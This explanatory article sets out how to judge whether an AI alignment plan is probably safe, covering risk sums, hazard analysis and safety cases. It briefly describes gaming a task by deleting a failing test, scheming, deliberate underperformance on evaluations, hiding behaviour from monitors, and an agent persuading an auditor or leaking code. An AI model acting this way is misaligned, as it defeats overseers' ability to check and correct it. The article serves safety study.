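# How to judge whether an AI alignment plan is probably safe

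## What does it mean to call an alignment plan probably safe?

An AI alignment plan describes how a developer intends to train, test and release an AI system so that it acts as intended, and includes rules for stopping if it does not. Some companies that build the most capable AI systems have published such plans, and independent researchers have proposed others.

Anyone who writes or judges such a plan works from a list of failure modes, which are distinct ways the plan could end in harm. A failure mode is known if someone has described it and unknown otherwise. Two known ones, reward hacking and scheming, come up very often. In reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a programming assistant told to make a failing test pass might delete the test. In scheming, a system pursues a hidden goal while appearing to be aligned, so it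 behaves well as long as it expects someone to be checking.

Calling an alignment plan probably safe means claiming that the total chance of catastrophe under the plan, from all known and unknown failure modes, is below a limit set in advance. A developer can have good evidence about each failure mode on its list and still have very little evidence that the total is below that limit.

### What a published plan contains

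In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan as of April 2025. Their example of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They address only severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. They leave the exact threshold open because they think society, not Google DeepMind, should set it.

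Shah and colleagues sort the routes to severe harm by who or what is at fault. Misuse is a user deliberately getting the system to cause harm. Misalignment, which includes scheming, is the system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system did not know it was causing, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out structural risks because addressing those would require new norms or institutions. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely.

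The developer guards against misuse by testing each model for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards if the scores cross a threshold: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, restricting access, and securing it against theft. A red team, a group whose job is to cause failures, then tries to get past the safeguards. A real attacker might put in far more effort than the red team, so the developer gives the team advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

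Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is training. People have trouble judging the work of a system more capable than they are, so the developer has AI systems help, for instance by having one copy of a model show a human judge the flaws in another copy's answer. The developer trains the model on the resulting judgements and looks for unusual situations in which it would still go wrong. The second defence is there in case training fails. The developer treats the model as a company would treat an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and using a monitor that needs little compute to pass the most suspicious actions to one that needs more. To check both defences, Shah and colleagues propose stress tests, in which a red team tries to show that some assumption in the plan is false, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence,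 that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Shah and colleagues call Google DeepMind's plan "a roadmap rather than a solution". They note that their four risk areas overlap and do not cover every possibility, and they leave goal drift and the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Google DeepMind did not claim to estimate the total chance of catastrophe, and a reader could accept every technical claim in the plan and still have no such estimate.

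### Judging a plan before the model exists

Evaluators can judge a finished model by running it, but an alignment plan has to work on models that nobody has trained yet, some of which may be more capable than the people checking them. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human level, and they think powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030.

They can plan under those conditions only because they assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as the inputs (computing power, research effort) grow fairly gradually. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, since AI systems that automate research could speed everything up. If the assumption holds, a developer can try the plan on each new generation of models, catch flawed assumptions as they appear, and prepare only for the next several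 steps up in scale. If AI instead went in a single leap from chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete, they think some major unforeseen problem would very likely turn up.

Continuity seems a reasonable assumption, but it may provide less assurance than it appears to, because a test can lose its value even while capability grows smoothly. Through small improvements, a model might become good enough at recognising tests that a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it was for the previous model. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise a version of this worry. They argue that highly capable models will probably be able to underperform on purpose when a developer measures them, and that the window in which a given capability is detectable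 may be narrow or nonexistent.

An older post on the blog Cold Takes, *AI safety seems hard to measure*, describes four problems, two of which affect how far findings about today's models apply to future ones. The "lab mice problem" is that weak systems don't show the behaviour researchers want to study, such as deceiving people, so working on them is like studying human medicine only on mice. The "first contact problem" is that nobody has any experience of systems vastly more capable than humans. The lab mice problem has eased since the post was written. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic, another large AI developer, has already demonstrated one of its own models trying to subvert its operators' goals, so researchers can now study this behaviour directly. The first contact problem is as hard as before, because an experiment on today's model is evidence about a future one only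 to the extent that the two are alike, and a safety plan has to argue separately that they are.

### Hubinger's criteria

Researchers were comparing alignment proposals well before companies published plans in this form. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asked the same four questions of each proposal. A year later, in an essay on how to become confident in the safety of a machine learning system, he recast the questions around what he called training stories. The two sets of questions correspond roughly as follows.

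| 2020 criterion | What it asks | 2021 counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | If the model really did optimise the objective it trains on, would people like that model? | Training goal alignment |
| Inner alignment | Will training in fact produce a model that pursues that objective? | Training rationale alignment |
| Training competitiveness | Could a team with a reasonable lead afford this training without throwing the lead away? | Training rationale competitiveness |
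| Performance competitiveness | Would the resulting system do the jobs people want advanced AI to do? | Training goal competitiveness |

Hubinger includes the competitiveness questions in a test of safety because of the "do nothing" proposal, which has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe but also does not change what would have happened anyway.

Hubinger first applies the criteria to a proposal to train an AI by reward in a simulated world that favours honesty, cooperation and acceptance of correction, and then have people inspect the result with transparency tools, which let them look inside the model. On outer alignment, he worries that nobody can predict which behaviour wins in so complicated a world. The agents might follow human instructions only to get resources, or they might cooperate with each other but not with humans. On inner alignment, he expects inspection to work well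 on a model that has learned a crude proxy for the objective, but badly on a deceptive model that is trying to fool the tools. Training could be expensive compared with plain language modelling, though that won't matter if reward-based training turns out to be necessary. Performance depends on whether anyone can build a world that rewards everything people want the system to be good at.

These verdicts are useful, but they are stated only as "plausible" or "unlikely". They also apply only to proposals in which the model is meant to optimise an objective, and some proposals have none. Microscope AI, for example, would train a model purely to predict, and people would then use interpretability tools to extract its knowledge.

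Training stories drop that presupposition. *Notes on How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, another reader's summary of the 2021 essay, describes their two parts, a training goal and a training rationale. The goal describes the wanted model in some mechanistic detail and explains why any model fitting that description would be safe. The rationale explains why training should produce such a model, including what constraints training imposes and what would nudge it towards the wanted model when other models satisfy the same constraints. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), co-written by Hubinger, summarizes the two parts as "the model we want" and "getting the model we want". The notes emphasize the word "any" in the goal. Having to argue that every model fitting the description is safe is a high bar.

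Hubinger's own example is a cat classifier. The goal is a network that recognises cats by the visual cues humans use, with no hidden agenda about cats. Researchers have since found that image networks rely on cues quite unlike human ones, so the story was partly false. The method is attractive because it lets people discover such errors, and it also exposes gaps in a plan. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* applies it to the simulated-world proposal above and finds the goal underspecified, because nobody had described an internal algorithm that would make the cooperation robust. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* applies it to OpenAI's published idea of training AI systems to do alignment research, and finds the company's account rather vague.

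A training story turns a plan into a list of assumptions, so a judge can ask how likely each one is to be true. Hubinger also wanted sensitivity analysis to show how far training would miss its goal if an assumption were slightly wrong, and whether the plan would then fail safely or catastrophically. According to the notes, this was more a hope than a working tool. Training stories are also limited because they cover what a developer does before release, so Google DeepMind's monitors and access limits during use mostly fall outside them.

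### An invented plan

Probabilities are easier to discuss with a case to attach them to. The plan below is invented, and so are its numbers.

A developer plans to deploy an AI research assistant that reads papers, writes and runs code, and designs experiments. The deployment will last one year, and the developer tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe in that time, meaning severe harm as Shah and colleagues define it. The developer has identified three failure modes: reward hacking, scheming, and misread instructions in unfamiliar situations. For example, a user might ask the assistant to free up space on a shared computer, and it might erase another laboratory's only copy of its results because nothing in training resembled that machine. (Google DeepMind's scheme would mostly classify this as a mistake.) For each failure mode, the developer has a remedy in training, a test before release and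 a monitor during use. If a test or monitor finds a serious case, the developer withdraws the assistant.

Write *r*, *s* and *m* for the chance that catastrophe comes about during the year through reward hacking, scheming or misreading, and *u* for the chance that it comes about through anything else. Then

P(catastrophe) ≤ *r* + *s* + *m* + *u*,

and P(catastrophe) is at least as large as the largest of the four terms. The term *u* has two sorts of failure in it: those that nobody has thought of, and those that somebody outside the company has described and the developer left off its list. Collman and colleagues report that the petroleum industry counts both as "unknown", since it asks whether the institution expected the risk, even if some individual knew of it.

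### Three standards

It is possible to ask three different things of the developer, and people often slide between them.

Whether the plan fixes the problems the developer has named depends only on *r*, *s* and *m*. If excellent evidence puts each of them at 0.2%, together they come to at most 0.6%.

Whether the plan is probably safe overall depends on the whole sum. If *u* is 0.3%, the total is at most 0.9% and the plan passes. If *u* is 3%, the total is at least 3% and the plan fails, even though the evidence about the named problems is the same. It would still fail if *r*, *s* and *m* were all zero. So a plan can succeed against the named problems without being probably safe, and more work on those problems cannot make up for a *u* that is too high.

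Calling the plan provably safe would require a mathematical proof that the system meets a precisely written specification. Fixing the named problems would not provide that proof, because tests sample only some of the situations a system may meet, while a proof has to cover every situation the specification describes.

A remedy can also lower one risk term while raising another. Shah and colleagues warn against using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it. In the invented plan, a developer who trained hard against visible reward hacking could lower *r* but raise *s* or *u*, and a test for reward hacking alone would show an improvement.

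A plan can also be probably safe while leaving a named problem unfixed, if the model is too weak to do severe harm even when it tries. Shah and colleagues thought this "inability" argument was appropriate for the models of April 2025 but warned that it might soon stop applying.

The developer only has estimates of *r*, *s*, *m* and *u*, and the overall chance of catastrophe should account for its uncertainty about them. For example, it might be 90% confident that its analysis is sound, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and allow a 10% chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. That is about twice the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the analysis is wrong.

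Collman and colleagues make much the same point about five companies' published safety frameworks, in editions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. They say none of the five stated how much residual risk (the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place) the company would accept. They compare the task to crossing a minefield, which requires avoiding the mines one can detect, getting better at detecting them, and allowing for mines one cannot yet detect. They found the last part largely absent from the frameworks. They are very pessimistic about AI in general, and think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence at the current level of understanding. Their complaint about the missing numbers does not depend on that view, because "We have addressed all the pathways we know of" is a claim about *r*, *s* and *m*, whoever makes it.

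### How much risk is tolerable

Some risk always remains, so somebody has to decide how much is too much. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), developed an influential answer after a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station asked it for guidelines. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust somebody to control it properly, and expect them to keep reducing it where possible.

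HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. The top region covers risks so high that HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. The bottom region covers risks that people regard as trivial, for which HSE suggests a guideline of a one-in-a-million chance of death per person per year. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if whoever creates it keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

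That phrase has a legal meaning, which goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the owner of a risk must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not. A measure can be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits, and HSE quotes case law that gives cost less weight as the risk grows.

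As a formula, the owner may decline a measure only if

*C* > *k* × Δ*p* × *L*,

where *C* is the cost, Δ*p* the cut in the probability of the accident, *L* the loss if it happens, and *k* a factor above one for gross disproportion. Take the explosion, with HSE's 2001 benchmark of about £1 million for each death prevented, so that *L* is £150 million. A measure that lowers the chance by one in a thousand is worth £150,000. With *k* at 10, a figure picked for illustration, the owner must spend up to £1.5 million on it and may then stop.

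Suppose the worst outcome is the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people. On the same benchmark, *L* is £8,000 trillion, and a measure that lowers the chance by one in a million is worth £8 billion before applying *k*. If we also count future generations, or treat the loss as unbounded, the right-hand side grows without limit for any reduction in risk. No cost is then grossly disproportionate, so the rule gives no point at which the developer has done enough. The sacrifice is also hard to estimate, because giving up advanced AI might mean giving up enormous benefits that nobody can price. Finally, the formula needs a value for Δ*p*, which nobody has for a failure mode that no one has yet described.

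HSE recognised that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are, and its framework puts such risks in the top region. Applied strictly to AI, that forbids deploying any system for which no one can rule out catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) offers a related principle: the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. This principle determines which risks deserve investigation, but not how small a risk must become before anyone may take it.

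A developer who means to deploy therefore needs a fixed ceiling on the risk as well as a duty to keep reducing it. The invented plan's ceiling of 1% is loose by the standards of industrial safety. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year, which is fifty times stricter, and for a much smaller disaster. HSE cautions that this criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. HSE was also firm that experts should give the public the best technical advice they can, but that the people who have to bear the risk should make the final judgement, whereas the developer in the invented plan chose the 1% by itself.

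## How are the known failure modes found, and how complete is the list?

The developer in the invented plan listed reward hacking, scheming and misread instructions, and the terms *r*, *s* and *m* cover only those three. Engineers in transport, nuclear power and the armed forces have made lists like this for decades using hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm.

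*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definitions of hazard, hazardous event and risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the case of the assistant that erases the only copy of another laboratory's results, the hazard is that the assistant has permission to delete files it may not understand, and the hazardous event is the deletion. The risk depends on how likely the loss is and how much the results mattered.

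### Four methods of searching

To carry out a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team from several professions maps a system as a series of parts or steps and asks how each one could fail, why, and what would follow. (In FMEA, a "failure mode" is a way for one part or step to go wrong, which is narrower than a way for the whole plan to end in harm.) The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. It multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

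Multiplying the scores is a weak point. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that the scores only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection gets 192, and so does one that scores 8, 3 and 8, although the second is far more severe. This could be a serious flaw for AI, because a rare catastrophe can easily rank below a frequent nuisance.

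Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works backwards. Analysts ask what could have directly caused it, then what could have caused each of those causes, and continue until they reach basic events that they don't need to break down further. They join the causes with logic gates. An "or" gate means any one cause is enough, and an "and" gate means all of them must occur together. If analysts can put a probability on each basic event, they can calculate the probability of the accident.

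*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, a 2024 paper on connected vehicles, describes how analysts carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They divide a process into nodes and operating steps, then use guide words to identify departures from what should happen. Suppose a monitor is meant to send suspicious actions to a human reviewer. With the word "no", the team asks what happens if the monitor sends nothing. With "more", they consider whether it could send so many actions that the reviewer stops reading them properly, and with "late", whether the warning could arrive after the action has run.

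Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) allows for accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA has its own definition of a hazard: a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.
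2. They draw the control structure. It shows the controllers (which may be people, teams, programs or AI agents), the commands each one gives, and the feedback each one receives.
3. For every command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard in any of four ways: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or too short a time. Each answer is an "unsafe control action".
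4. They work out why each unsafe control action might happen. Often the controller has a false picture of the thing it is controlling.

### Two analyses of the invented plan

Suppose the developer asks one team to analyse the research assistant with FMEA. The team maps the technical parts: the training remedies, the tests before release, the assistant's access to other computers, and the monitor. They check how the monitor handles very long jobs and find that it reads only the beginning of each log, so it would miss a deletion near the end. They also notice that every test machine was freshly installed, and that none resembled a shared laboratory computer with ten years of files on it. Each fault belongs to a particular part and has a fairly obvious repair.

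Another team uses STPA on the same plan and looks at one command, the developer's decision to withdraw the assistant.

| Unsafe control action | Result | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not withdraw the assistant after a serious alarm | The harmful activity continues | The last forty alarms were false, and the staff on duty assume this one is too |
| The developer withdraws it when stopping does harm | It stops halfway through moving files, and neither copy is complete | Nobody planned for stopping it in the middle of a job |
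| The developer withdraws it too late | The damage spreads | The staff on duty need approval from a manager whose deadline depends on the assistant |
| The developer ends the withdrawal too soon | The assistant returns with the same fault | Staff take a quiet week as proof of a repair |

The FMEA team missed all of these because its map contained only technical parts, and no part had broken. A wider map would have caught some of them. Hospital teams, for example, use FMEA on people's work. The STPA team would have noted that the monitor might fail to raise an alarm, but it would not have learned about the long logs unless somebody looked inside the monitor.

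Experience in radiotherapy suggests that flaws in how people work deserve at least as much attention as faulty equipment. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* cites a professional task group's finding that treatment errors came more often from workflow and process than from equipment and software.

A fault tree can show how much a missed cause changes the numbers. Suppose there is a 4% chance during the year that the assistant misreads an instruction and does something that would end in catastrophe unless somebody stopped it. Suppose also that the monitor would miss such an action 5% of the time. If the tree contains only those two events, joined by an "and" gate, then *m* is 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2%. Now add the possibility that the monitor raises the alarm but the staff respond too late, and suppose this happens with 10% of alarms. Then

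*m* = 0.04 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.58%.

With *r* and *s* at 0.2% each and *u* at 0.3%, the upper bound on the total rises from 0.9% to 1.28%, so the developer can no longer show that the plan meets its 1% limit. Misread instructions were on the developer's list from the start, so an incomplete analysis can make the estimates for known failure modes too low, as well as leave other failure modes off the list.

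### Hazard analysis of advanced AI

Mylius reported in 2025 that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mentioned expert workshops and internal discussions but described no systematic method for finding hazards. To see what such a method would add, Mylius applied one, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to a scenario from a published sketch of a safety argument. In the scenario, an AI agent does research inside an AI company, nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the company fears losing confidential code.

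Mylius started with 18 hazards from an earlier threat model, focused on one, and traced four unsafe control actions back to possible causes. In one case, the security team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish urgent research. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and they wrongly believe that closer monitoring will be enough. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work, which requires that the agent can communicate with the auditor and that the auditor is open to persuasion. In a third, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of an ordinary software bug, and nothing checks that the command worked.

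These are plausible problems, and a review of the model alone would miss most of them. Still, the exercise is only a demonstration. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so a careful second look was likely to find more causes. Mylius did not have another team try a different method on the same scenario, and accepts that other systematic methods might reach similar results. Mylius also took the 18 hazards as given, so the exercise does not show how well STPA would find hazards missing from the threat model. Mylius recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developer.

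Such a trial can be small. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

STPA does not produce probabilities, but a judge of the invented plan needs some estimate of *r*, *s* and *m*. The nuclear industry usually estimates such probabilities through probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers identify the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how likely each one is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this method is hard to apply to AI. An engineer can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but a neural network does not divide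 into parts with known failure rates. It may also find ways of meeting its objective that its designers never considered, so a fault tree that was once adequate may become incomplete.

The adaptation has three main elements. Assessors search for hazards by going through aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its specialised knowledge and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). They trace possible paths from those aspects to harm in society, and from possible harms back to those aspects. Then they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A software workbook combines the results into a report card.

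For the invented plan, a review of affordances would quickly lead the assessors to ask which files the assistant can delete. The bands would help less with the final decision. If the assessors put *m* somewhere between 0.1% and 1%, the top of that band uses up the developer's entire limit, and narrowing it would require evidence the developer may not have. The total on the report card also covers only the risks the assessors thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample margin for the rest and acknowledge that no current method can fully guarantee safety.

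Feakins and colleagues are more concerned that work on AI safety arguments concentrates on dangerous capabilities at the moment of release, whereas safety engineers in other industries look for hazards from the design stage until the system goes out of use. They also think it is unclear which events count as hazards. For example, training a system on an objective that differs from what people want could count whenever it happens, only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming. A team that counts only catastrophic cases could dismiss a small problem that later grows with the system's capabilities.

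### How much do separate lists overlap?

One way to test whether hazard analysis produces complete lists is to have two teams analyse the same thing. If both lists are nearly complete, they should nearly match. Researchers have tried this in hospitals and clinics.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) studied a London service that monitors patients taking a blood-thinning drug. Five staff members spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA, while five others with matching professional backgrounds spent two hours on a structured "what if" exercise. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same map of the service.

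| | "What if" exercise | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The disagreement extended to the most serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it thought needed further work, and none of them had a full match on the other list. Seven of them, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

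In an earlier comparison, Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams apply the same method, FMEA, to the same two antibiotics. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) reports that each team found about 50 failure modes, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams did not agree on a top five. One team proposed 26 remedies and the other 39, with nine in common.

The results were probably affected by the groups being small and busy, by most participants having little experience of the methods, and by the clinic's groups having unequal amounts of time. Nine of the ten participants at the clinic said the process needed longer. Lack of time is a common problem in practice too. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a 2026 study of hospital care for children and adolescents, found that staff completed only 8 of 19 proposed analyses, and that participants could not find the time for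 seven of the others. AI companies could afford larger teams and longer studies. Some of the mismatch also reflects judgement about what counts as the same risk, and the two researchers who compared the clinic's lists agreed only moderately at first.

More time might not have helped the teams find what they both missed. Shebl and colleagues checked the antibiotic lists against incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. Of the 22 incidents suitable for comparison, only 13 (59%) were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses. The sample is small, and reported incidents are not a full record of what goes wrong, but omitted doses were the most commonly reported problem and neither team had thought of them. A HAZOP team that applied the word "no" to "give the dose" would have had a good chance of finding this failure.

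At the clinic, the shared map caused some of the omissions. It stopped at the boundary of the service, so neither group paid much attention to communication with family doctors, although earlier investigations had identified this as a key problem. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left the subject off the final list because it did not fit the map. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by mapping only its own systems. In the invented plan, for example, the lost results belong to a laboratory that may have no relationship with the developer.

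Using several methods helps, because people notice different things when they start from different questions. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, examined 62 studies, three-quarters of which used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). One study applied both FMEA and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to a form of precisely targeted radiotherapy. The analysts found 132 failure modes with FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them with STPA. Failure modes and causal scenarios are different units, so the larger number doesn't mean the STPA list is more complete. Hindmarsh and colleagues conclude that the methods address distinct aspects of risk and can lead analysts to different causes and remedies.

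Team discussion also helps. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021), staff at a British radiotherapy centre first scored 34 failure modes separately. For half of them, the individual scores for severity, probability or detection differed by more than five points. When the staff met to settle the scores, they removed two failure modes and added four.

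A developer that does all this well can explain why each hazard is on its list, which methods its teams used, and what they left outside the map. It cannot claim that the list is complete, and the same is true of published lists such as Anthropic's nine pathways to harm. Even close agreement between two teams would be weak evidence of completeness if they had worked from the same map. Poor agreement does not by itself show how much is missing. Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate that the clinic might have about 190 risks in total, but their assumptions may not hold.

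### Hazard logs and changing capabilities

Safety engineers keep the results in a hazard log, a running record of hazards that someone has to control. Feakins and colleagues say an organisation can link the log to a tracking system that assigns actions for each hazard that remains unacceptable. They think AI developers are well placed to start such logs because they already publish test results and system cards (documents that describe a model's risks and safeguards). Unlike a system card, which describes one model at one time, a log would record the same hazard from one model to the next.

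An entry in the invented developer's log might record that the assistant can delete files on shared computers. It would list the safeguards, the engineer responsible, and the evidence that the safeguards work. It should also list the assumptions behind that evidence, for instance that the assistant can reach only its own laboratory's machines and that the staff on duty receive no more than ten alarms a day. If either assumption stops holding, the developer has to reopen the entry.

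A list of failure modes for an AI system can often go out of date. A developer might close an entry because the current model is too weak to cause severe harm, as Google DeepMind's plan allows, but the next model could be strong enough. A new tool can also make a closed entry relevant again, even if the model stays the same. If an assistant gains access to email, for example, a misread instruction can affect people outside the laboratory. Even a better monitor might create a hazard if it raises so many alarms that staff stop checking them carefully.

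Besides reopening the old entries, the developer needs to repeat the search whenever it changes the model, its tools or its users, because a more capable model may bring hazards that the earlier teams had no reason to consider. It should also repeat the search after incidents, which may follow paths that the analysts missed or dismissed. Mylius argues that STPA makes these updates easier because its diagram of controllers and commands helps analysts see which parts of the analysis a change affects.

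Potts and colleagues recommend that teams also write down the issues that seem to fall outside an analysis, and review them regularly in case the analysis should cover them. At the clinic, this would have kept the issue of patients' understanding of their treatment on record after the workshop set it aside. The invented developer could log the danger to other laboratories' data before any team has analysed it.

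## How does a safety case link a plan to its evidence?

A hazard log shows what could go wrong and what the developer has done about it, but not whether those measures are enough. To show that, the developer needs an argument from test results, drills and design records to the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe. A safety case is this argument, written down so that other people can challenge it.

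### Origins and parts

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and 1992 regulations require them for offshore energy installations. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain why the practice spread. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show that a product was safe by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the company must itself argue that the system is safe, and reviewers presume it is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

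Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, a scope, an argument and evidence. The objective defines "safe enough". Their sample objective for an AI system is that the chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people stays below one in ten million per year. The scope defines the system, the setting and the changes that the case allows for. In their example, the case allows for as much improvement from better prompts and supporting software as the developer expects in a year. If the model improves more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

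A safety case covers one system in one setting, whereas a company's safety framework applies to all its most capable models. A developer could write a safety case around its framework, but it would have to show that staff followed the framework and also argue that following it keeps the risk acceptable. Published plans often leave out that argument.

Safety engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. In goal structuring notation (GSN), rectangles hold goals, which are claims the developer has to establish, and parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. "Solutions" at the bottom of the diagram are references to data or results. Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) is a similar notation that places an explicit argument between each claim and whatever supports it. This argument is easy to forget. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI template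 that rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists many kinds of evidence, including tests, studies of a model's inner workings, expert judgement, formal methods and records from actual use, and acknowledges that a real safety case will mix them.

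### A small case for the invented plan

A GSN diagram for the research assistant might read as follows.

- Goal 1: over the coming year, the chance of catastrophe from deploying the assistant is below 1%.
  - Context: this version of the model, with these tools, users, machines, monitor and staff.
  - Strategy: add up the named failure modes and everything else.
  - Goal 2: *r*, the risk from reward hacking, is at most 0.2%.
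  - Goal 3: *s*, the risk from scheming, is at most 0.2%.
  - Goal 4: *m*, the risk from misread instructions, is at most 0.3%.
    - Strategy: follow a misreading from the mistake to the failure to stop it.
    - Goal 4.1: the chance of a misreading that would end in catastrophe unless somebody stopped it is at most 4%. Solution: trials on old, cluttered, shared computers.
    - Goal 4.2: the monitor misses at most 5% of such actions. Solution: tests with the harmful action near the end of a very long log.
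    - Goal 4.3: staff respond too late to at most 2.5% of alarms. Solution: unannounced drills.
  - Goal 5: *u*, the risk from everything else, is at most 0.3%. Nobody has developed this goal yet.

The figures under goal 4 give 0.04 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.025), or just under 0.3%, which brings the total to just under 1%. In the earlier fault tree, staff responded too late to 10% of alarms and the plan missed its limit. The diagram shows how far that rate must fall for the plan to meet its limit, and which evidence would show that it has fallen that far.

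It also shows where a critic could accept all the evidence and still attack the argument. Multiplying 4% by 5% assumes that the monitor catches harmful misreadings as well as it catches the actions in its tests. If an unfamiliar machine confuses both the assistant and the monitor, the 5% figure from the tests doesn't apply.

The developer can cite its hazard analysis as evidence for Goal 5. The analysis would support a claim that the developer's teams searched carefully, but not the figure of 0.3%.

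### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) presents an influential framework for arguing that advanced AI systems are safe, adapted from methods such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). The developer first describes the arrangement of models, software and people it wants to deploy, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the arrangement into smaller systems and assesses the harm each could cause alone, followed by the harm they could cause by interacting.

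A developer can choose among four kinds of argument that a given system will not cause an unacceptable outcome. Clymer and colleagues compare the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
| Control | The robber is in jail | The AI could not cause one under the restrictions in place |
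| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The AI could cause one but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure | A credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe |

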